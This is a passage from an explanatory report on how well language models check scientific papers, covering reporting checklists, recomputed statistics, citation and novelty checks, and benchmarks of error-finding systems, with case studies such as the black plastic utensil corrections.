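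This weakness may come partly from the fact that He and colleagues asked each model to list only the items that were faulty or did not apply, so anything it overlooked counted as a pass. GPT-4o-mini, which had to assess every item and give reasons, tended to err in the other direction. On a benchmark of 50 trials, it was right 97% of the time when it marked an item as met, but it identified only 77% of the items that papers met.

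The two studies also differ on what counts as a correct answer. Under CONSORT, authors should report important changes to their methods after the trial began, and many papers mention none. He and colleagues treated this silence as a reporting failure, so they counted "not applicable" as an error. Srinivasan and colleagues held that the item does not apply if nothing changed, and that their model was wrong to call it unreported. They dropped four items of this type from their main analysis, and acknowledge that this probably inflated the model's overall performance.

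The difficulty remains with newer models. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and five human reviewers assessed 17 rheumatology papers using STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies. Both models agreed perfectly with every human on whether each paper gave its objectives and discussed its limitations. But on whether each paper explained how its authors had handled patients lost to follow-up, Gemini and the most senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict.

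Bilgin and colleagues suggest that an experienced reader can work out what happened to those patients from a table or flowchart, whereas the models relied on explicit wording. But they had told the models not to infer missing details, so the models may just have been following instructions. The result for any single item is also uncertain because the sample was only 17 papers.

The choice of model can affect a paper's score more than the paper itself does. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compares three models' scores for the same 20 trials. GPT-4o gave an average score of 80.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. A journal that required 90% would have accepted five of the trials using GPT-4o and none using either of the other models. On individual items, agreement between pairs of models ranged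 from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.49. The study had no human ratings of these trials, so it can't show which model was most accurate. It cites an earlier comparison in which two trained people reached a kappa of only 0.53 on allocation concealment (keeping the next patient's assignment hidden from whoever enrols patients).

Results on other checklists are similar. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), on the checklist for systematic reviews, cites an evaluation in which models overestimated adherence by 23 to 30% compared with experts. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, ratings of a model's output differed in 25.3% of 2,860 cases. The model's mistakes were in judging whether a passage was good enough, and it never invented information.

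This suggests asking the model to quote the sentence that satisfies each item. Someone who knows what the item means can check the quotation in seconds. The checker needs that knowledge because He and colleagues found that models often cited a description of how researchers generated the random sequence as proof that they had concealed it. When a model reports that an item is missing, a person has to search the paper to confirm it.

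### Recomputing the numbers

Arithmetic has a right answer, so checking it is closer to verification in the strict sense. The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the numbers from the text and tables.
2. Write down a relation that they must satisfy.
3. Compute it with code. A model that works out a long calculation in words can slip, while code will do exactly the sum it is given.
4. Report any mismatch, with the printed value and the computed one.

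Fixed programs did this before language models were in general use. One, statcheck, recomputes p values in psychology papers. For example, a paper might report "t(28) = 2.20, p = 0.018". The *t* value measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, and the 28, called the degrees of freedom, reflects the sample size. From these, statcheck calculates a p value of 0.036, twice the printed value. The authors may have run a one-sided test without saying so. Such a test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves p.

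GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) tests averages of whole numbers. Suppose 22 people rate a product from 1 to 7 and the paper gives a mean of 3.48. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must be too, but 3.48 × 22 is 76.56. The nearest possible totals, 76 and 77, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so no set of 22 ratings can average 3.48.

The mean could still be correct. If one person skipped the question, 21 ratings totaling 73 would give a mean that rounds to 3.48. If each person's score was itself the average of five questions, there were 110 answers, and a total of 383 would also give 3.48. With 100 or more answers, every mean with two decimal places is possible, so the test can't detect any errors.

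A language model can help with these complications. It can read the methods section to find how many people answered and how many questions made up the score. It can also take numbers from a table or an oddly worded sentence, whereas statcheck needs results in American Psychological Association format.

A model can also propose relations that neither program tests, such as whether a percentage matches its count and total. The CONSORT study by He and colleagues lists 847 badly reported items as 15.0% of 5,550 and 835 inapplicable items as 15.3%. The correct figures are 15.3% and 15.0%, which indicates a harmless swap of the two percentages.

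The other mismatch affects the paper's main score. Within any category, F1 cannot exceed the midpoint between precision and recall, so the average F1 over several categories cannot exceed the midpoint between average precision and average recall. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, average precision is 0.699 and average recall is 0.496, so average F1 can be at most 0.598, but the paper reports 0.634. Either a number is wrong or the researchers averaged in a way they did not describe. The conclusion that models are poor at finding omissions would probably still hold after a correction, since even the higher score leaves little room for a good result on those items.

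A checker that is free to choose which relation to test can also raise false alarms. YesNoError reported on its page that it had processed 40,318 papers, but the counts it listed for five sources add up to 43,692. A checker that reported this mismatch as an error could be wrong, since one paper can appear in two repositories and so be counted twice.

A fixed program is safer than a language model for the checks it can perform. It tests every result it recognises, gives the same answer each time, and has known limits, so a journal can say exactly what has been checked. A model may skip a table or choose the wrong relation between numbers without any sign of the error. It is sensible to have the model find the numbers and the assumptions behind them, and a tested program do the calculation.

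### The black plastic utensils

A well-known arithmetic error appeared in an October 2024 *Chemosphere* study of flame retardants in black plastic household products, some of which are made from recycled electronics. The researchers estimated that a person using contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms of one retardant, BDE-209, per day. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reference dose, an intake unlikely to cause harm, of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

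For an adult of 60 kilograms, the reference dose is 7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day. The paper printed 42,000, so the estimated intake appeared to be 83% of the reference dose when it was about 8%. Many news outlets repeated the warning. *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) changed the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose to say that it "remains an order of magnitude lower than" the dose.

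Tsybulnik and colleagues write that an AI model identified this error. By other accounts, people found it and then showed that a model could have found it too. Toxic-Free Future (2025), the advocacy group where two of the corrected paper's authors work, thanked the scientists who had reported the mistake and said the authors sent their correction to the journal on 26 November 2024. Showing that a model can find a known error is weaker evidence than a blind search, because nobody hears about the papers on which the same prompt found nothing or raised a false alarm.

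The episode led the software engineer Steve Newman to start the Black Spatula Project, an open group of volunteers who wanted to learn how many errors models can find and how serious those errors are. Their system extracted a paper's text, tables and images and passed them to a reasoning model, sometimes several times, with instructions on what kinds of error to look for. By March 2025 they had analysed about 500 papers. According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, they were testing models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, at 15 cents to several dollars a paper.

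The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht founded YesNoError after seeing the Black Spatula Project and funded it with a dedicated cryptocurrency. YesNoError had analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months. *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), a blog post by Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care that reproduces part of a *Nature* article, reports that the Black Spatula Project approached authors privately about its findings. YesNoError listed flagged papers on its website, many before anyone had checked the flags.

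Neither group could say much about how accurate its system was. The Black Spatula Project estimated that its system "is wrong about an error around 10% of the time", according to the *Nature* article quoted by lennxa in *AI Checks Papers for Errors*. This seems to mean that one flag in ten was mistaken, a precision of about 90%. The estimate does not cover errors the system missed. YesNoError had measured its false positives on only about 100 mathematical errors, according to *AI Checks Professors Work* (2025), although most of its flags were not about mathematics.

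lennxa thought a 10% error rate a small problem, because people would have to check only the flagged papers instead of the whole literature. But each flag needed an expert in the right field, and Newman said that finding these experts was the project's greatest bottleneck. Scale makes this harder. YesNoError's page listed 3,544 issues, so even at the Black Spatula Project's estimated rate about 350 of them would have been wrong, many with a named author's paper attached.

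These figures are for models that developers have since replaced several times. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reported that agents had become good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases.

### When the arithmetic is right and the estimate is wrong

After the first correction, the multiplication in the black plastic paper was right. Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* reported that the intake estimate itself was still correct. The formula for that estimate came from a 2018 study by Stuart Harrad, an environmental chemist. The article quoted him as saying that the rest of the findings "were perfectly plausible".

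The estimate was more than four times too high. In July 2025 the journal published a second correction, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2025), which explained that the authors had misinterpreted Harrad's formula. The corrected intake was 7,900 nanograms a day, or about 2% of the reference dose. To find this error, a checker had to read the 2018 paper and compare its method with what the authors had done, because multiplying 7,000 by 60 again would not have exposed it.

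Recomputing the new figure has the same limit. The correction gives it as 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, which does come to about 7,900. The 250,000 is the median concentration of BDE-209, in nanograms per gram, in four of the nine kitchen utensils the laboratory analysed. The authors left out two peelers because nobody puts a peeler in hot oil, and three utensils with too little of the chemical to measure. Running code can't show whether that was the right choice, because it depends on how people cook and what the estimate is for. The authors say they don't know how often people use a given utensil, or whether its grip touches the oil.

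The study's main finding did not depend on either calculation. The researchers screened 203 products and found high levels of flame retardants in 17 of them, and neither correction changed those measurements. An editor who rejected the paper for its multiplication error would also have rejected a result that outside chemists considered consistent with earlier work.

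## Checking citations and claims to be first

The second error in the black plastic paper came from misreading an earlier study, and a checker could find it only by opening that study. The manuscript alone seldom shows whether a cited work exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, or whether someone had already published what the paper presents as new. A model's reliability on these questions therefore depends heavily on what it retrieves.

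### Whether the cited work exists

A language model that writes references from memory may combine real authors' names, plausible titles and well-known journals into works that nobody wrote. Some authors paste these into their papers without looking them up. Checking a reference takes four steps:

1. Separate it into authors, title, journal, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code registered for a publication).
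2. Look up the identifier and see whether it leads to the named work.
3. If it doesn't, or if there is no identifier, search for the title in several databases and then on the web.
4. Compare every field with the closest record, and have a person look at whatever still doesn't match.

A model without retrieval has only its memory to go on. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured how well that works and how much retrieval adds. Their test has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine, nearly all from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The others have one of 14 kinds of fault, such as a DOI that leads nowhere or a real title with another paper's authors. Most of the faulty references are artificial, but 108 came from real papers. These are some of the results for a subset of 1,119 references:

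| Checker | Faulty references found | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1, searching three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6, free to call a checking program | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| The same program first, then Sonnet 4.6 on undecided references | 99.0% | 3.7% |

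In the last two rows, the same model and program find the same share of faulty references, but one arrangement raises more than ten times as many false alarms. Models that could search freely tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Because no database is complete, they wrongly flagged many genuine papers. In the last row, the program settled the references it could and passed only the rest to the model. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat that result as an upper bound.

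Memory can also fail on recent papers, as the argument about past knowledge predicts. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% in the main test. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have later cutoffs, did about as well on the recent papers as on the older ones, but Kim and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had seen the recent papers' records in training.

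False alarms matter because faulty references are rare. Suppose 20 references in 1,000 are faulty, the 2% that Kim and colleagues consider realistic. Sonnet 4.6 working from memory would flag about 18 of them and 158 genuine ones, so only one flag in ten would be right. The program and model used in sequence would flag nearly all 20 and about 36 genuine ones, so roughly one flag in three would be right. If only 4 references in 1,000 were faulty, nine in ten flags would be wrong even with the program and model in sequence.

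Other tools have the same weakness. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 of the genuine ones but missed 15 of the faulty ones.

Turning on a model's web search does not replace the full procedure. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, nearly all from 2025, 100 references to judge with search enabled, half of them valid. The models averaged 38% accuracy and accepted only 15 of the 50 valid references. This is worse than chance, which suggests that the references were unusually misleading and that the models might do better on an ordinary list. By contrast, *CiteCheck* (2026) reports that retrieving records and comparing them field by field was 5.7 percentage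 points more accurate than the best result from asking a model directly.

### Invented references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate of invented references. The team searched for the titles of 111 million references from papers in four archives. Some real references also fail to match, because of typing errors or because no database lists the work, so they used the unmatched share from before language models became popular as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive for social science and law. They estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025.

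An audit in *The Lancet* found that the share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, as reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Both studies found a steep rise, but their counts differ widely. According to Badalova and Mayr, the *Lancet* audit found 4,046 invented references in PubMed Central papers over more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for the same archive in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit left out references without an identifier and, as Practical Neurology notes, estimated precision but not recall, so it may have missed many. Zhao and colleagues did not classify individual references, so anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate their figure. The true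 number probably lies between the two.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly an automated count can go wrong. The paper's first version reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter later reread the reference lists from the authors' source files instead of PDFs, and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The original program had garbled many identifiers and had read no citations from 16 of the papers.

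Nine of the 13 were mixtures of real publications. One gave the correct identifier for a paper called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and an altered title. A checker that only looked up the identifier would have passed it, so the comparison has to cover every field.

Checking flagged references by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references in computer science papers. Sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing them and confirmed 739 as invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, checked 464 candidates by hand and found 30 invented references.

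Journals catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. An invented reference leaves one sentence without support and doesn't show that the paper's own result is wrong, but it is some evidence of carelessness. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones.

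### Whether the source supports the sentence

Papers seem to cite real sources that don't support the citing sentence far more often than they cite invented ones. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review of the medical literature in which about a quarter of citations misreported their source, and 11.9% did so seriously.

To check a citation, a model has to work out what the sentence attributes to the source, obtain the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence. Liu and colleagues tested only the last step. They gave eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,453 citing sentences, each with a passage from the source. About a third of the citations were correct, and most of the rest had errors that researchers had introduced deliberately.

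The models had the most difficulty with errors of meaning, such as citing a finding about Twitter as if it applied to all social media. Reasoning before answering seems to help models explain errors more than detect them. It raised the average F1 score by 13.0 points when they had to name the type of error, but by only 1.4 points when they had to say whether the citation was correct.

Finding the right source is a separate difficulty. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) describes an audit of the papers that models cited when answering unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the papers existed. Two models, one of them among those audited, judged from each paper's title and abstract whether it supported the statement it was cited for. One model judged that 15.9% of the papers gave no support at all, and the other judged that 10.6% gave none. Both figures could be too high, because the support may be in the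 body of a paper and not in its abstract.

The wording of the question matters too. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six models judged whether sources were relevant to a statement and whether they supported it. The models often disagreed about the relevance of sources that were on topic but contradicted the statement. For example, a textbook that defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum is relevant to the claim that the series is a finite sum, even though it contradicts that claim. As with reporting checklists, asking the model for the sentence that supports the claim is safer, because a person can then read it.

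A referee should also check any source that a model cites to support its objections. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 30% of GPT-4o's statements had no support in the sources it gave, even with web search.

A source can also match the paper's claim exactly but be unreliable because the journal has since retracted it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 widely discussed articles, all retracted at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. Given the title and abstract, the models described 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted, often because nothing in the text mentioned a retraction. When they reported a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason.

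Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three other retracted articles, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. When the models were given the full text, eight of their nine answers were right. They could recognise a retraction notice in the text but rarely recalled one from memory. Thelwall did not test models with web access, but a checker that looks up each cited paper's current record should avoid most of this problem.

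### Whether the result is as new as the paper says

A claim to be first is true only if nothing published earlier did the same thing. The checker has to begin by stating exactly what is supposed to be new, since "the first treatment for X" could mean the first in mice, the first in people or the first that works. The checker then searches for earlier work, using the paper's terms and those that other fields might use, reads the closest results in full and compares them with the claim. The report is most useful when it includes the closest earlier work and what the new paper adds to it, so that a specialist can judge whether the difference is real.

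One earlier paper with the same result refutes a claim to be first, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Suppose that 100 papers claim to be first and 20 of them are wrong. A search that finds the earlier work for half of those 20 identifies 10 false claims and returns nothing for the other 90 papers, 10 of which are also wrong. So when the search finds nothing, the chance that the claim is false falls only from 20% to about 11%.

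Searches can miss earlier work that uses different terms, is written in another language, or has the result in the middle of a proof about something else. İlter had titles to search for, and 19 real works were still missing from the databases in his audit. Somebody checking novelty usually doesn't know what title to look for, which makes earlier work even harder to find.

Existing tests provide little evidence of how well models do this. For *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 1,684 papers from a 2023 language-processing conference and gave models the sentences from each paper describing its contribution. They then compared the models' written assessments of novelty with the human reviewers' comments. Even the best general-purpose model covered only about 24% of the reviewers' points. Adding retrieved material lowered coverage for nine of the 11 general-purpose models, and Wu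 and colleagues suggest that this material may have distracted the models from the paper.

These scores measure how closely a model's assessments resemble those of reviewers, who may be wrong about what is new. The "correctness" score compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments, so a model could score perfectly while praising the wrong things. The human reviewers scored lower than most of the models on relevance, which measures how closely an assessment follows the authors' own description. The models also saw only part of each introduction, and newer models have since replaced most of them. To measure whether models can check claims to be first, researchers would need to use papers whose claims are known to be true or false and let the models search for earlier work.

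### A group theory result from August 2026

A recent dispute in mathematics shows how many separate claims can be involved. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced proofs by an internal model, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For more than 25 years, nobody had found a non-sofic group.

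The Rényi Institute (2026), where Gábor Kun works, explained how the proof used earlier results. In *On sofic approximations of Property (T) groups* (2016), Kun proved that finite networks approximating a group with property (T), a strong form of rigidity, can be split into well-connected pieces called expanders after small changes. Kun and Thom (2019) then showed in *Inapproximability of actions and Kazhdan's property (T)* that if an approximation on a single expander is good enough, any group that commutes with the property (T) group must also have close finite approximations.

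OpenAI's model found a way to match Kun's separate pieces and extract one expander to which the 2019 theorem applied. It then chose a commuting group that lacks the approximations the theorem guarantees, so assuming that the whole group was sofic leads to a contradiction.

The manuscript named both earlier results as its main inputs, but the announcement said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) writes that he complained to OpenAI that it could not say this and also rely on a 2019 paper "in a crucial way". OpenAI changed the wording. The original wording was defensible in a narrow sense, because nobody had settled the main question in that time, but most readers would have concluded that the field had made no progress.

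A model could have caught this conflict by comparing the announcement with the dates in the manuscript's references. Finding it from the announcement alone would have been harder, because a search for "sofic" in titles finds the 2016 paper but not the 2019 one, and Thom says that his and Kun's approach was not the main line of attack on the problem. Accounts of the dispute also need checking. Howlett names Thom as a co-author of both papers in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, although Kun wrote the 2016 one alone.

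Thom had discussed these techniques at length with ChatGPT in the preceding months. He also asked OpenAI whether those conversations had reached the model, which a literature search could not settle. An OpenAI mathematician replied that this "did not happen", but Thom later called that answer misleading. He accepts that the techniques were already public, so the model's use of them doesn't show that it learned them from him.

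None of this affects whether the theorem is true. OpenAI also supplied a formal proof in Lean, and Weisstein lists several later papers by other mathematicians with further examples of non-sofic groups. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so it would also accept a borrowed argument. Howlett reports that the mathematician Steven Miller made a stronger complaint about another of the ten results, on packing spheres in high dimensions. Miller says its central argument first appeared in a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI presented it as new. If he is right, the proof is less original than it seemed, but its validity is unaffected.

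A claim can also be new because it is false, since nobody else could have proved it. Earlier work therefore helps in judging whether a claim is correct as well as whether it is new. If a search finds that another group had already reached the same result independently, the paper's claim to be first is false, but its result is more likely to be right.

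## Searching a whole paper for errors

The simplest way to use a model as a checker is to upload the manuscript and ask what is wrong with it. This is harder than checking references or arithmetic, because the model has to work out which of several hundred statements to examine and what kind of error to expect. Missed errors are also hard to notice, because the list of problems the user gets looks much the same whether or not it includes the one that matters.

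Scores on this task have risen a lot since the spring of 2025, partly because models have improved and partly because researchers differed in how they chose the errors and decided which flags were right.

### Results from 2025

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced an early test, SPOT, in May 2025. SPOT uses 83 papers from ten fields, all dating from 2024 or later. Their authors had acknowledged 91 errors, including 37 in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images and 18 mismatches between text, tables and figures. Each model received a paper's full text and images and had to locate and describe every error it could find.

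OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with a recall of 10.1%, and several models scored close to zero.

The low precision is partly a result of the scoring. Any flag that didn't match a listed error counted as false, and most of the papers have only one listed error. Judging by its scores, o3 raised about 315 flags, or nearly four per paper, so its precision would have been only 29% even if it had found all 91 errors. But when experts examined the unlisted flags on withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science, they found only one that was probably a genuine error, a surface area printed in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres.

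The experts also described how the models went wrong. The mathematics paper had a gap in the argument behind two of its theorems, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only the one section that the gap didn't affect. In the materials paper, o3 flagged an acid concentration of 0.2 moles per litre as contradicting the stated optimum of 0.006 to 0.016, but the higher figure was for the acid before mixing and the optimum was for the final mixture. The paper doesn't include the calculation that connects them.

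Repeated runs of the same model often gave different results. On a slightly different measure of recall, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. The type of error mattered even more. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. Google has since reported better results on errors in equations and proofs.

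Zhang and Abernethy got a higher score from o3 at about the same time. They gave it 245 of the withdrawn papers they had collected and let it report up to five problems in each. In 48.2% of the papers, two models both judged that o3 had named the error the authors had stated. About four-fifths of the papers were in mathematics or physics, and many of the SPOT errors that o3 was good at finding are also in those fields. On the 48 SPOT errors detectable from the text alone, o3's recall was 34.6%, so the mix of errors explains part of the difference.

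The estimate of precision changed even more. Zhang and Abernethy asked the judging models whether each flag described a real problem in the paper, instead of whether it matched a list. By that standard, o3's average precision was 29.5%, nearly five times its score on SPOT, although no human checked the models' verdicts.

Later in 2025, Xi, Rao and colleagues built *FLAWS*, a test made of planted errors selected to be difficult. They had a model list the main claims of papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, then rewrite passages so that one of the claims no longer held. They discarded any error that the same model could find when it read the altered paper afresh. Only about 5% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote passed this and the other filters. The finished test has 713 altered papers with one error each.

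Each model could return up to ten passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best. Its first choice matched the planted error in 9.0% of the papers, one of its first three did in 19.2%, and one of its first ten did in 39.1%. The filters had removed the errors that were easy for a model, so these figures are estimates for hard errors only. They may be too high, because a model could get credit for quoting the right passage without explaining what was wrong with it.

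GPT-5 also found 30.9% of the errors it had written itself, even though Xi and colleagues had kept only those it failed to find on its first attempt. Somewhat looser scoring the second time explains part of this. But the result fits the evidence from SPOT that another run can find errors an earlier one missed.

### Planted errors in papers newer than the models

Zubeldia and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests. They used 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all newer than the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies, each with one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so they inserted 357 errors in total instead of 360.

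The errors came in three grades. A subtle citation error might misquote a value by slightly more than its stated uncertainty, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. The general errors ranged from a typo to an abstract that contradicted the results.

The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each of five checkers found, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning. All five worked from long instructions on what to look for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run programs and download papers, and it used the same model as the checker in the row above. Skepthical combines models from three companies.

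| Checker | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 / 26.7 | 57.8 / 57.8 | 45.2 / 62.2 | 35.6 / 57.8 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 / 57.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Claude Code | 26.7 / 60.0 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
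| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |

Skepthical had the best total in astrophysics (70.6%) and GPT-5.5 the best in machine learning (81.1%). With only 15 papers in each field, the margin of error on each total is about six percentage points. The totals may also be slightly too high. Three models judged whether each review had identified each error, and a human who rechecked 132 of their decisions on one paper disagreed with five, all cases where the models had given credit. Companies have since released newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the best scores today are probably higher.

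These results are hard to reconcile with the strict form of the argument about past knowledge. The best systems found most of the errors in the 30 papers' numbers and equations, even though none of the papers could have been in the training data.

But a reader could find many of the errors without judging a new result. In one paper, Zubeldia and colleagues' program changed a constant from 360 to 370 in one section and left it as 360 in two others. In another, it altered the formula for the Lorentz factor, a standard quantity in relativity that any model will have seen many times. A reader can catch the first error by comparing passages and the second by remembering the formula.

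The general category also includes cosmetic errors, such as "affect" for "effect". In astrophysics, the ten stronger systems found on average 53.5% of these but only 41.0% of middle-grade errors, which matter much more to whether a claim is right. The middle grade included descriptions of the method that disagreed with the results and mentions of checks that appeared nowhere else in the paper.

### Instructions, tools and what gets checked

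The wording of the request can matter as much as the choice of model. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With nearly 6,000 words of instructions adapted from Skepthical's, Gemini's score more than tripled and Opus's rose to 53.3%. GPT-5.5's score hardly changed in astrophysics but rose by 17 points in machine learning.

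Much of the benefit came from naming the kinds of error to look for. A 471-word version of the instructions that did little else brought GPT-5.5 to 68.9% in astrophysics, about level with Skepthical. But 17.1% of its flags on the clean copies were wrong, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's. The longer instructions cut GPT-5.5's share of wrong flags to 3.4% but also lowered its recall somewhat.

Tools helped only when the model used them. Given the one-sentence request, Claude Code only read the PDF and replied, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. Given the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of the numerical errors. It could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it found only 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, whose program downloads cited papers automatically instead of leaving the decision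 to the model, found 46.7%.

Skepthical's mathematics audit, which uses algebra software, identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that the system found in astrophysics. Models reading the whole paper caught the others. The numerical audit identified 27 of 36 errors and the citation audit 11 of 21. Most of the errors that these two audits missed were in statements the system had never selected for checking.

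Even a completely reliable check can't find an error in a sentence it is never run on, which is a basic difficulty with searching a whole paper. Skepthical, for example, checks at most 13 cited statements per paper, however many there are. It would help to ask a checker to list everything it examined as well as the problems it found, so that the user could see which claims it skipped.

A second system can catch some of the errors that the first misses. In astrophysics, Claude Code found 91.1% of the numerical errors and Skepthical found 80.0%, and whether one found an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. If they were fully independent, the two together would find about 98% of such errors. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper and Claude Code an estimated $1.73, so running both is fairly cheap.

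Training a model on human reviews did not help. OpenReviewer-8B, which was trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found only 1.7% of the errors in machine-learning papers, probably in part because it is a small model. Still, a model can evidently learn to write like a referee without learning to find errors.

### Errors about work the model already knows

The two fields differed most in citation errors. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18.2% of these errors in astrophysics and 57.8% in machine learning. It had no access to the cited papers in either field, so it could compare the citing sentences only with what it had learned in training.

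Zubeldia and colleagues considered two explanations. The machine-learning errors may have been easier to catch. Fourteen of the 45 were errors that someone familiar with the field could reject without opening the source, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong paper. Only four of the 45 astrophysics errors were like that. The models may also know the machine-learning literature better.

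Both seem to be true, but the second matters more. The three models working without tools found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. If the machine-learning errors had been as hard to spot as the astrophysics ones, by Zubeldia and colleagues' classification, the models would still have found 39.6% of them. So only about a quarter of the difference between the fields came from easier errors. Skepthical, which reads the cited papers, scored much the same in both fields.

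A model working from memory will be weakest where the literature is most recent or least covered in its training data. In a small field, it will probably miss misquotations that it would catch in machine learning. Retrieval solves much of this problem for statements about earlier work, but not for the new claim itself, because no earlier paper contains the right answer.

To check a paper's new claim, a model has to use the paper's own derivations and numbers, and the earlier results they depend on. Familiarity with the field seems to matter less for this than for checking citations. GPT-5.5's score for citation errors was 40 percentage points higher in machine learning than in astrophysics, while its score was 16 points higher for mathematical errors and 12 points higher for numerical errors.

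### How many flags are wrong

Most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had a "false-positive rate" below 10% on the clean copies, meaning that fewer than one flag in ten was wrong. The share of sound papers that receive a wrong flag can be much higher. For example, if a system raises seven flags per paper and 4% of its flags are wrong, roughly a quarter of papers would receive at least one wrong flag, assuming the mistakes are spread evenly.

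Mathematical flags were the least reliable. For the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. One likely reason is that authors often skip steps or write a standard result in an uncommon form. In the mathematics paper from SPOT, o3 flagged a correct use of a theorem in a form that rarely appears online.

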